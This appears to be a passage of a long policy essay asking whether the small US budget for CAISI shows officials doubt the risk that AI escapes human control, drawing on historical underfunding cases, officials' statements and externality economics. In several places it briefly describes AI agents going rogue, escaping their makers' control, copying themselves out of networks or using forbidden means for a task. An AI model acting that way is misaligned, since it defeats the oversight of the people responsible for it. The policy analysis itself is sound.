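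Three hypothetical legislators will each fund CAISI's expansion only if they believe that the risk is real and that federal money would reduce it. Legislator C doubts the risk but thinks federal testing would help if the risk existed.

| | The risk is real | Federal money would reduce it | Fund the expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | Yes | No | No |
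| Legislator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members reason correctly, but the majority's answers are inconsistent. Under what Pettit calls the premise-centered procedure, the chair would take a vote on each condition and derive the funding decision from the results, and the expansion would pass. Under the conclusion-centered procedure, members vote only on the money, and the expansion fails. Appropriations roughly follow the conclusion-centered procedure, since the bill contains sums and members never have to vote on whether AI could escape human control.

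The doubt reading is wrong here about two of the three legislators, who do believe the risk is real. An observer who sees only the refusal could still reach it by assuming that federal money would obviously help. An observer who knows that the majority believes in the risk could make a different mistake and conclude that most members think money is useless.

The gap widens with more conditions. Two more could be that the government, rather than AI companies, should pay, and that a larger CAISI would not become a heavy-handed regulator. If there is also a fourth legislator, D, and each of the four rejects a different condition, three-quarters of them believe in the risk but none vote for the money.

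How often this happens depends on how much the two beliefs overlap. If 60% of a chamber accepts the risk and 60% trusts federal money to reduce it, the share that holds both beliefs could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and would be 36% if the two were unrelated. The expansion gets a majority only if more than five-sixths of the members who believe in the risk also believe in the remedy. The two beliefs are probably somewhat correlated, since people who study a danger often come to favor a particular remedy. The dilemma is therefore a reason not to infer disbelief from the vote alone, but it doesn't show that most members believe in the risk.

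### When it is fair to hold the government to its actions

This view could seem to excuse institutions too easily, since no particular person has to answer for the result. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the claim that Congress can't form an intent as "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that groups like Congress act and make decisions, and that people can work out what those decisions mean from the legislative context without imagining what was in anyone's mind.

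Pettigrew describes a university where nobody thinks women's work is worth less than men's, but the pay scales and promotion procedures treat it as if it were. In a sense, the university believes that women's work is worth less, and women who work there can fairly demand a change without proving that any administrator is prejudiced. Similarly, it is fair to say that the federal government treats loss of control as a small problem if its overall conduct fits that description. Critics are wrong to infer from that description what Babin or an official in the budget office privately thinks.

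Showing that the government itself, as an agent, disbelieves in the risk requires more. List and Pettit describe a group agent as a collection of people organized so that the group has beliefs and goals and can act on them. Pettit argues that such a group must keep its judgments consistent over time. For example, a party that has promised not to raise taxes and then promised more for defense can't vote on whether to increase all other spending as if it had made neither promise. Congress doesn't hold its committees to this kind of consistency, and one committee can endorse CAISI while another leaves its funding unchanged. List counts states among the likely group agents, but puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a particular group is one.

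If critics treat the government as a single agent, they have to find a belief that fits everything it does, including the October 2026 guidance in which three federal agencies advised companies to prepare for control incidents. The belief that the danger deserves advice but not much public money, perhaps because companies should deal with it themselves, fits better than total disbelief. If the government thought loss of control was impossible, it would have little reason to advise companies to prepare for it.

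It is fairer to blame the people who control the money when they have had a clear warning and a real chance to act. Warnings about loss of control were already common when Congress settled CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget, six months before the July hearing on OpenAI's rogue model. The appropriators working on fiscal 2027 can also consider that incident and the agencies' guidance, so if they choose $10 million again, it will be harder to excuse. A stopgap law that only continues the old rate would be weaker evidence, since Congress may have passed it without considering CAISI.

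Critics can also fairly hold a legislature to reasons it has given in public. Bell, a law professor, argues that official explanations of a statute deserve legal weight because the legislature has proclaimed them, whatever its members privately wanted. If appropriators wrote that they had kept CAISI small because loss of control was too remote to justify more, critics could hold Congress to that reason. A $10 million ceiling alone does not show why Congress set it.

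Officials can also be responsible for what they failed to find out. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone pouring a drink gets a text message warning that a bottle in the fridge contains white spirit (a paint thinner). They don't open the message to see which bottle it is, and they poison their guest. They are liable even though they didn't know the drink was harmful. Pettigrew applies the same standard to a tobacco company that arranges its internal procedures so that it never officially learns that cigarettes contain carcinogens.

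This standard could apply to CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly ended. If officials stopped the reports to avoid learning about a danger, they would be responsible for their ignorance even if they sincerely thought the risk was small. That would not follow if the reports stopped because staff had left. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

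## Risks that officials accepted and still underfunded

Low spending is good evidence of disbelief only if officials who do believe in a danger usually pay to reduce it. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a small budget is if officials doubt the danger than if they believe in it. Suppose officials who doubt a danger underfund it 95% of the time, and officials who believe in it do so 10% of the time. A small budget is then 9.5 times as probable if officials are doubters, and someone who started at even odds should become about 90% confident that they are. If believers underfund dangers as often as doubters do, a small budget is not evidence of either belief or doubt. Past dangers can help us estimate the ratio, provided officials recorded their beliefs somewhere other than the budget.

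### Pandemics

In November 2005, President George W. Bush said at the National Institutes of Health that the country would probably face another influenza pandemic at some point, and he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following eight months. A deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how much harm poor preparation could do.

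US officials continued to warn about pandemics after funding to prepare for them had fallen. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the United States remained vulnerable to a pandemic that could cause massive death and disability and damage the world economy. That year the federal program that prepares hospitals for emergencies received about $265 million, roughly half of what it had received in 2004. Federal grants to help state and local health departments prepare had fallen from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million. In March 2020, after Covid-19 arrived, Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency money, and three weeks later it passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion.

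The pandemic case is limited evidence because Coats did not set health budgets, and the government was also paying for vaccine research and a medical stockpile. But it shows that a warning can stay in official assessments for years while the programs meant to address the risk shrink.

### Terrorism before September 2001

In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, sent senior colleagues a memo about the fight against al-Qaeda. "We are at war," he wrote. "I want no resources or people spared in this effort." The memo was internal, so Tenet wasn't writing to impress voters. It had little effect, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. Tenet was supposed to direct the other intelligence agencies, but he did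 not control their budgets.

The FBI's 1998 strategic plan made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority. But the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* reports that the bureau's counterterrorism spending, which had tripled in the mid-1990s, stayed fairly constant from 1998 to 2001. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. Some officials said the bureau's leaders were unwilling to move resources, while others blamed Congress and the White House budget office. Agents also had little incentive to switch to counterterrorism, because the bureau judged them by arrests and convictions, and a long intelligence investigation might never produce either.

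Most federal counterterrorism spending was outside the FBI's budget, so that budget alone was a poor measure of federal concern. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), using White House figures, gives a total of $6.5 billion for fiscal 1998 and a request of $9.3 billion for 2001. *Combating Terrorism* (2001), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the 2001 total at about $11 billion. But these totals covered every kind of terrorism, and the Commission judged that the United States had put orders of magnitude more effort into containing Serbia in the late 1990s than into fighting al-Qaeda.

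Within days of the September 11 attacks, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency spending, though many people expected about half of it to go to New York, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism*. GAO later calculated that funds designated for combating terrorism rose by 276% over fiscal 2001 and 2002, including a 106% increase that came from widening the definition to include homeland security.

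This case also offers some support for the doubt reading. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous. The Commission inferred from the pace of their policies that they had not fully grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. It also had other evidence for this. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. Even Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote of hundreds of American deaths rather than thousands when he urged the national security adviser, a week before the attacks, to imagine the day after a strike.

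So the modest effort did partly reflect officials' beliefs, since they accepted that the threat existed but underestimated its size. Officials today could be underestimating loss of control in the same way. The Commission thought early action was generally difficult for this reason: "It is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor."

### Asteroids

Congress declared in a 2005 law that near-Earth objects "pose a serious and credible threat to humankind" and told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 meters wide by 2020. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. That was about 0.02% of the agency's spending and less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

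By 2019 NASA's planetary defense budget was $150 million, about 40 times the 2009 level. In a conference paper, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2023) found that the official policy did not drive the increases. NASA first requested a substantial increase five years after the law, to $20.4 million, and requested a second in 2014, to $40 million. Both requests coincided with new asteroid initiatives. SpaceNews also links the early growth to the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a now-abandoned plan to bring a boulder from an asteroid close enough for astronauts to visit. NASA had to find a suitable asteroid first, so a project with a different purpose helped pay for the search.

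Officials may have accepted that the asteroid threat was real and still judged that it called for only the original $4 million, because a large impact is very unlikely in any given year. But that doesn't explain why the budget grew about 40-fold between 2009 and 2019. The danger did not grow that much, and by 2011 astronomers had reduced the uncertainty about it by finding more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer. Anyone who inferred NASA's beliefs from its budget would have concluded that the agency had become far more worried. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people may have contributed to the later increases, but the first increase came before it.

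The larger sums did not end the underfunding. NASA had projected a fiscal 2023 budget of $174.2 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, but then requested only $39.9 million and proposed a two-year delay, as *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports. In 2025, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* still listed inadequate resources among the planetary defense program's problems.

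### What voters reward

Elections can give a politician who believes in a danger a reason to underspend on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by combining county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and natural disaster damage, for every state except Alaska. Relief spending mostly went to people who had suffered losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion a year in damage.

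Healy and Malhotra estimated how the vote for the president's party in each county varied with relief spending, preparedness spending and disaster damage in the three years before an election. They controlled for the party's previous vote share, lasting differences between counties and the national swing. This let them test whether the party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual.

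Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, and on average each extra vote corresponded to about $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error was small enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Voters also rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris from a whole town.

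They then estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 in reduced damage per dollar spent. Including the benefits in later cycles, with a 4% interest rate and a 6% annual loss of effectiveness, brings the total to about $15.

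The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. The estimate's standard error implies a return of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar within one cycle. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably do less good if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Even so, most of that range implies that the government was spending too little.

Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending another $1 per person on preparedness in 2000, or $291 million in total, would have produced a net benefit of about $4.07 billion. The same money spent on relief would have won the president's party roughly 10,800 votes, at $27,000 a vote. That is a small gain in an electorate of 100 million, but preparedness spending would have won none, and much of its benefit would have come after the president left office. A president who believed every warning about floods could therefore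 still have chosen to spend the money on relief.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention earned a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to referendum.

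Both results can be true, because the survey told people what each governor had done, while actual voters may never hear about a flood-control project that worked. If so, Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' preferences without checking whether voters knew about such projects. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Short has since argued in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened".

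Politicians who expect no reward for prevention have a reason to underspend on it even if they are wrong about voters, so who is right about voters matters little when inferring officials' beliefs from budgets. CAISI's work is especially hard to take credit for because nobody can point to the accident that a test prevented, and few voters could notice a change of $90 million. But electoral incentives can't explain everything. The government spent heavily on airport security after September 11, which Healy and Malhotra attribute partly to its visibility.

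A disaster elsewhere can also make prevention popular for a while. Experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In November 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, as did 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. Such support may not last, even where the disaster happened. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood protection among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters called it their top concern.

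### The Year 2000 fault

The government did spend heavily to prevent the Y2K computer problem, which had barely done any harm. Many computers stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900 and failed or produced false records. In February 1997 the White House budget office estimated that repairing federal systems would cost $2.3 billion. In 1998 President Clinton chose John Koskinen to lead a national council on the problem, and that October Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money. The federal government eventually spent about $8.5 billion.

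Some critics later called the Y2K effort excessive, because countries that had done much less also got through the New Year without serious trouble. Even if the critics were right, officials believed in the danger and paid to prevent it before it had done much damage.

Preparing for the Year 2000 computer bug was easier than preparing for a pandemic or an attack for three reasons. Everyone knew the date, and it fell within Clinton's term, so he could not leave the consequences to a successor. Programmers knew how to fix the problem by finding the dates in the software, rewriting the code and testing it. And each agency owned its computers, so its own payments and records would fail if it did nothing.

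| Danger | Known date | Known repair | Clear owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes | Yes | Yes, whoever ran the computer |
| Asteroids | Only after astronomers find the object | Largely, through telescopes and deflection | Yes, NASA |
| Al-Qaeda before 2001 | No | Partly | No, several agencies shared the job |
| Pandemics | No | Partly, through vaccines and stockpiles | No, federal, state and private bodies shared it |
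| Loss of control of AI | No | No | Disputed between companies and government |

In 2005, an agency was responsible for the asteroid risk and there was a fairly clear remedy, but the work still received very little money for years, so those two features don't guarantee funding. The deadline may have mattered most, and it even helped with terrorism for a few weeks. In December 1999, when people were already nervous about computer failures, Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed information widely, and senior officials gave terrorism frequent attention. The 9/11 Commission found that the government relaxed after the New Year.

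Loss of control has no agreed date, and researchers don't have a fix that they know will work on much more capable systems. The federal government also doesn't own most of the systems involved. An official who believed in the danger would therefore find it harder to get money to address it than to fix the Year 2000 computer bug, and might reasonably be less sure what to spend it on.

### How far the likelihood ratio falls

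If officials who believe in dangers of this kind underfund them 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.6. An observer who started at even odds would be 61% confident that the officials doubted the risk, instead of 90%.

The historical cases can't establish that 60% figure, because the best-known ones are a biased sample. Suppose officials accept 100 dangers, fund 80 of them well and 20 badly, and disaster follows in one of the well-funded cases and ten of the others. Ten of the 11 disasters would then involve underfunded dangers, even though officials underfunded only one danger in five. Covid-19 and September 11 are well known because prevention failed. If officials who believe in a danger underfund it only one time in five, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, and low spending would still raise an observer's confidence that officials doubt the risk from 50% to 83%.

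Healy and Malhotra's study is less vulnerable to this problem because it used every county with suitable data and covered thousands of ordinary disasters. Its results suggest that underspending on prevention was routine, at least for natural hazards. Loss of control also resembles the neglected dangers more than the Year 2000 fault. Both points favor a ratio closer to 1.6 than to 4.75, which would make the small AI safety budget weak evidence that officials doubt the risk. The al-Qaeda case suggests that the budget may be better evidence of how large a disaster they imagine.

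## Doubt about the risk as an explanation

Budgets are weak evidence of what officials believe, but officials have also talked about AI risk in speeches, posts and interviews, and several of the most senior have dismissed at least part of it. Whether their doubts explain the low spending depends on what they doubt. "Disbelief" can mean at least five different attitudes, some of which would justify a larger budget than CAISI has.

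### Five attitudes and the budgets they justify

| Attitude to loss of control | Budget it would justify |
| --- | --- |
| Impossible | Nothing to prevent it, though testing for misuse could still be worthwhile |
| Possible but very unlikely | Only very cheap measures |
| Real but distant | Research now, and more testing as the danger gets closer |
| Real but smaller than the danger of losing to China | Generous research funding, but no rules that slow American developers |
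| Real but not yet measurable enough to spend on | Money for measurement first |

An official who thinks loss of control is very unlikely should still fund protection against it if the protection is cheap enough, and the lower the probability, the cheaper it must be. Suppose the official puts the chance of the worst case at one in a million and expects an extra $90 million for CAISI to remove a thousandth of that risk. At the value the government assigns to a statistical life, that reduction is worth about $4.8 million, so the official should reject the spending.

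The $90 million could still be worth spending if the catastrophe were decades away. If it is 20 years away and future harm is discounted at 7% a year, each dollar of harm counts as 26 cents today. The break-even probability then rises from 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 14,000, still far below the superforecasters' median of 2.1%. A better reason to wait than discounting is that researchers will understand dangerous systems better when those systems are closer. But training specialists and doing basic research take years, so an official who expects the danger in 20 years should pay for some of that work now.

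An official who mainly fears losing to China has a reason to oppose rules that slow American companies, but not to oppose safety research, since a university laboratory that studies how to control AI agents doesn't slow anyone down. Funding that research does use money that could go to speeding up AI, but $90 million is less than 2% of the $5 billion pledged for the Genesis Mission.

Even safety rules might cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimates that the main safety bills of the time would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, mostly through complexity, staffing and delay. The next round of demands might add another 1%. If American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, a 2% cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. These are rough guesses, based partly on conversations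 with people at AI companies. The essay does acknowledge that ten rules costing 10% each could change the outcome of a close race.

The complaint that nobody can measure the risk is an argument for a bigger testing center. Suppose a $1 billion safety program has a one-in-ten chance of producing $5 billion in benefits and is otherwise useless. Its average benefit is $500 million, half its cost, so the government shouldn't fund it. But a test that showed in advance whether the program would work would be worth up to $400 million, because the government would have a one-in-ten chance of a $4 billion net gain and could otherwise avoid spending the $1 billion. An official who wants better measurements but prefers to keep CAISI's funding at $10 million needs another reason, such as a belief that no test could settle the question.

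So, of the five attitudes, only the first two clearly justify a tiny budget.

### What officials have said

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's attitude at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also argued that when a huge, established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

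These remarks don't address how likely AI is to escape human control. Vance came closest to the subject when he compared AI to weapons like the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before. He said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty" in the right ones. The comparison is about misuse, since a sword can't act against the person holding it. Vance also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". An official could say this because he considers safety less urgent than growth and competition, whatever probability he gives to a catastrophe.

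David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has been blunter. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025, using a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized his main point as being that fears of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. He still held this view in September 2026, two months after Congress discussed the rogue OpenAI model. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

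Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) had been a harmful distraction and had effectively been proved wrong. His claim is about timing, so someone who accepts it could still think that such systems will be dangerous when they arrive.

President Trump made the strongest denial. In September 2026 he wrote on his social media site that fears of AI becoming a superintelligence that threatens human existence were a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He also said he would not allow a slowdown in AI development.

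Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. That position concerns who should have authority over the technology, and it is compatible with any view of the danger. In July 2026 he told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, which suggests he sees some value in its work, but most of that work concerns risks other than loss of control.

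Together, these statements are good evidence that senior officials doubt the most extreme outcomes. They are weaker evidence about loss of control in the broader sense, because an official can think that human extinction is a fantasy and still expect AI agents to break into computers without being told to.

### The reasons for doubt

Sacks gave his reasons in the August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced with approval. He argued that people who feared catastrophe had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well, and companies kept overtaking each other, which Sacks thought would be impossible during a rapid take-off. The models were also specializing, with different strengths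 in coding, mathematics and personality.

His first conclusion about control was that competition produces a balance of power. If several companies have similar AI systems, no single system can dominate the rest, and people can use some of them to defend against others. His second was that the models had no goals of their own. People had to supply the context, write detailed prompts and check the output, then repeat the process until the result was useful.

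Sacks worried about a different danger, an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. He thought this was the most likely bad outcome and that a market with one dominant company would make it easier. Someone with this fear could see a powerful federal safety office as part of the problem. His view therefore supports deregulation as an explanation for the low spending, as well as doubt about the risk.

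The argument from competition is a reasonable objection to one kind of catastrophe, in which a single system takes over by getting far ahead of everyone else. A close race makes that less likely. But people could also lose control of an AI agent that is no more capable than its rivals. It could copy itself out of a company's network or damage a power grid, for example. Competition also increases the number of advanced systems that could fail, and companies that train their models in similar ways may give them similar faults.

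The argument that models lack goals is weaker now that developers deploy many models as agents. People still give the agents their tasks, but an agent can pursue a task by means that its operator has forbidden. The federal guidance on control incidents deals with this problem, whether or not the agent has goals of its own.

Marginal Revolution's view of GPT-5, the OpenAI model released that month, was similar to Sacks's. The blog praised the model but said it counted against the more extreme forecasts, whether destructive or utopian. That was a fair conclusion from one release, although a single model can't show how quickly later ones will improve. Sacks himself wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". An official who takes that caveat seriously has a reason to fund testing, so that someone is watching for the change.

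### Signs that the doubt is only partial

*America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy the White House published in July 2025, treated control as an unsolved problem. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. It recommended a research program, led by DARPA with help from CAISI and NSF, on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (making systems withstand attempts to trick them).

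All three would help to prevent loss of control, but the plan's main reason for the research was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Someone could support the program for that reason without fearing loss of control, so the passage is only modest evidence of concern about it. The plan's section on national security risks dealt mostly with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are mainly dangers of misuse.

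The administration did much more in autumn 2026. ABC News reports that in September Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. This suggests such reports influenced policy within weeks of his remark about a hoax. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day the White House presented the pact, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance's position on regulation had changed little since Paris.

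The executive order that accompanied the pact made "super intelligence" the official term for AI and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Neither provision addresses loss of control.

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. He did so after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Trump also said it would protect American lives, but he set out no specific actions or oversight (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Jay Clayton,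 the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

The Force began as a project about American leadership, but some of its later work concerns loss of control. It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then told AI companies to report incidents, including rogue behavior by their systems, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials would have no use for reports of rogue behavior if they thought AI could never act against its makers' wishes.

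The Force's main job is to carry out the pact with six developers, as Daws (2026) explained in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the pact's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors could examine whether a company can shut down a misbehaving agent, or they could spend their time on cybersecurity and child safety. The pact is also not binding.

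Trump has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. ABC News doesn't specify which risks, and they could include loss of control, job losses or Chinese espionage. The council's general task is to recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The order that set up the council made the president's science adviser and his special adviser for AI its co-chairs, and those posts went to Kratsios and Sacks. If a council with this task and these co-chairs concluded that loss of control was a serious danger, that would be stronger evidence than the same conclusion from people already known to worry about it.

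The US and Chinese governments have also discussed AI risk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments could use the channel to warn each other about an escaped AI agent, but it could be just as useful after a cyberattack that one side wrongly blamed on the other, so its existence doesn't show which danger the officials had in mind.

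The presidents met again in November, and in its account of the talks China called for AI to remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That principle mostly concerns delegation, where commanders choose to give a machine too much authority. It would help prevent loss of control only if the machine obeyed the limits on its authority.

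These steps make it hard to argue that the whole government considers loss of control impossible. But they cost little, so they don't show how much officials would pay to prevent it. Officials also disagree among themselves. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the Force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

### Doubters in the White House and the budget in Congress

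Even sincere and widespread doubt in the White House could explain only part of CAISI's budget. The $10 million figure dates from fiscal 2024, when Biden was president and neither Vance nor Sacks worked in the White House. The Trump administration, which has the most outspoken doubters, has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, more than Congress has ever given the center.

This doesn't mean that the White House fears loss of control, because the center could spend the extra money on Chinese models or cyberattacks. But it makes doubt about the risk a poor explanation for the $10 million figure. Doubt is a better explanation for why the White House hasn't asked for the $100 million that Obernolte had in mind.

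The appropriators' own beliefs matter more, but they may not have firm ones. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many did not feel informed enough to make decisions about it. These dangers are different from loss of control, and local officials don't set federal budgets. But if members of Congress are similarly unsure, their lack of an opinion would explain more of their inaction than doubt about the risk would.

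### Whether officials mean what they say

Statements about AI risk also help politicians keep their allies. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion campaign by billionaires in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and some have funded a lot of AI safety research. That account gives investors who want fast growth and conservatives who dislike regulation a common opponent, and it lets them dismiss warnings about AI without answering the arguments.

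A public statement is weak evidence of what officials believe if they would probably make it either way. Suppose nine in ten White House officials who doubt the risk would publicly call the warnings a panic, and six in ten who privately accept it would do the same out of loyalty. Doubters would then be only 1.5 times as likely as those who accept the risk to say this. Sacks's August 2025 post is better evidence because he gave detailed reasons and said the situation could change.

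Signs of concern have the same problem. Trump announced the Force a month before the midterm elections, when the public was increasingly anxious about AI. An official who thought the danger was imaginary could still have supported the Force to reassure voters.

Astral Codex Ten tests whether the argument about China is sincere by comparing it with the same people's views on chip exports. Sacks opposed safety rules but also worked to loosen restrictions on selling American AI chips abroad. The essay cites an Institute for Progress estimate that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. That loss is far larger than the 1% or 2% the essay attributes to safety rules. The essay concludes that people who hold both positions didn't reach them through a sober analysis of the race.

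Supporters of chip exports reply that China will be slower to develop its own chips if it can buy American ones. The essay answers that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and then learned to make it. Even if the essay is right, it shows only that competition with China isn't these officials' main reason for opposing safety rules. They could still doubt that AI will escape human control.

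The chip dispute also suggests that low spending doesn't always mean officials are unconcerned. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office responsible for stopping chip smuggling, had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts thought was too little. Someone judging by that budget would conclude that officials weren't worried about China's progress in AI, but officials talked about it constantly.

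## The view that developers should pay as an explanation

An official can fear loss of control and still think that AI companies, rather than taxpayers, should fund the testing and research to prevent it, because the companies build the systems and expect to profit from them. This view is similar to the polluter-pays principle in environmental law, under which whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it.

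If officials give CAISI only $10 million a year because they think developers should pay for AI safety, they should also be looking for ways to make AI companies pay, because companies have good reasons to spend too little voluntarily.

### Why companies spend too little on their own

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders can lose at most that much, because the law protects their other property from the company's debts. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would cost $4.83 quadrillion at the government's value of a statistical life, so the company would bear about one 4,800th of the loss and the rest would be an externality.

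If a $10 million test would lower the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million, it would be worth about $4.8 billion to the country but only $1 million to the shareholders. A company that cared only about its own value would therefore skip it. The company's staff would die too, but counting the lives of 10,000 employees at $14.2 million each would add only $142,000 to the value of the test.

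The problem is much smaller for ordinary accidents. If an AI agent does $50 million of damage to another firm's network, its developer can afford to pay for all of it, so a law requiring payment would give the developer the right incentive to prevent such damage.

Safety knowledge is also a public good, because one company's use of it leaves no less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it after publication. For example, a method for catching agents that evade their restrictions might cost $50 million to develop and save each of six companies $20 million. The six would save $120 million in total, but a company that paid for the method alone would lose $30 million, so each would rather wait for a rival to develop it. A compulsory levy of about $8.3 million each would leave all six better off.

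Companies publish some safety research because it attracts staff and reassures customers. They have less reason to do work that mainly helps competitors or bystanders. Someone has to organize payment for that work, but the money can come from developers instead of taxpayers.

### Regulators that charge the companies they oversee

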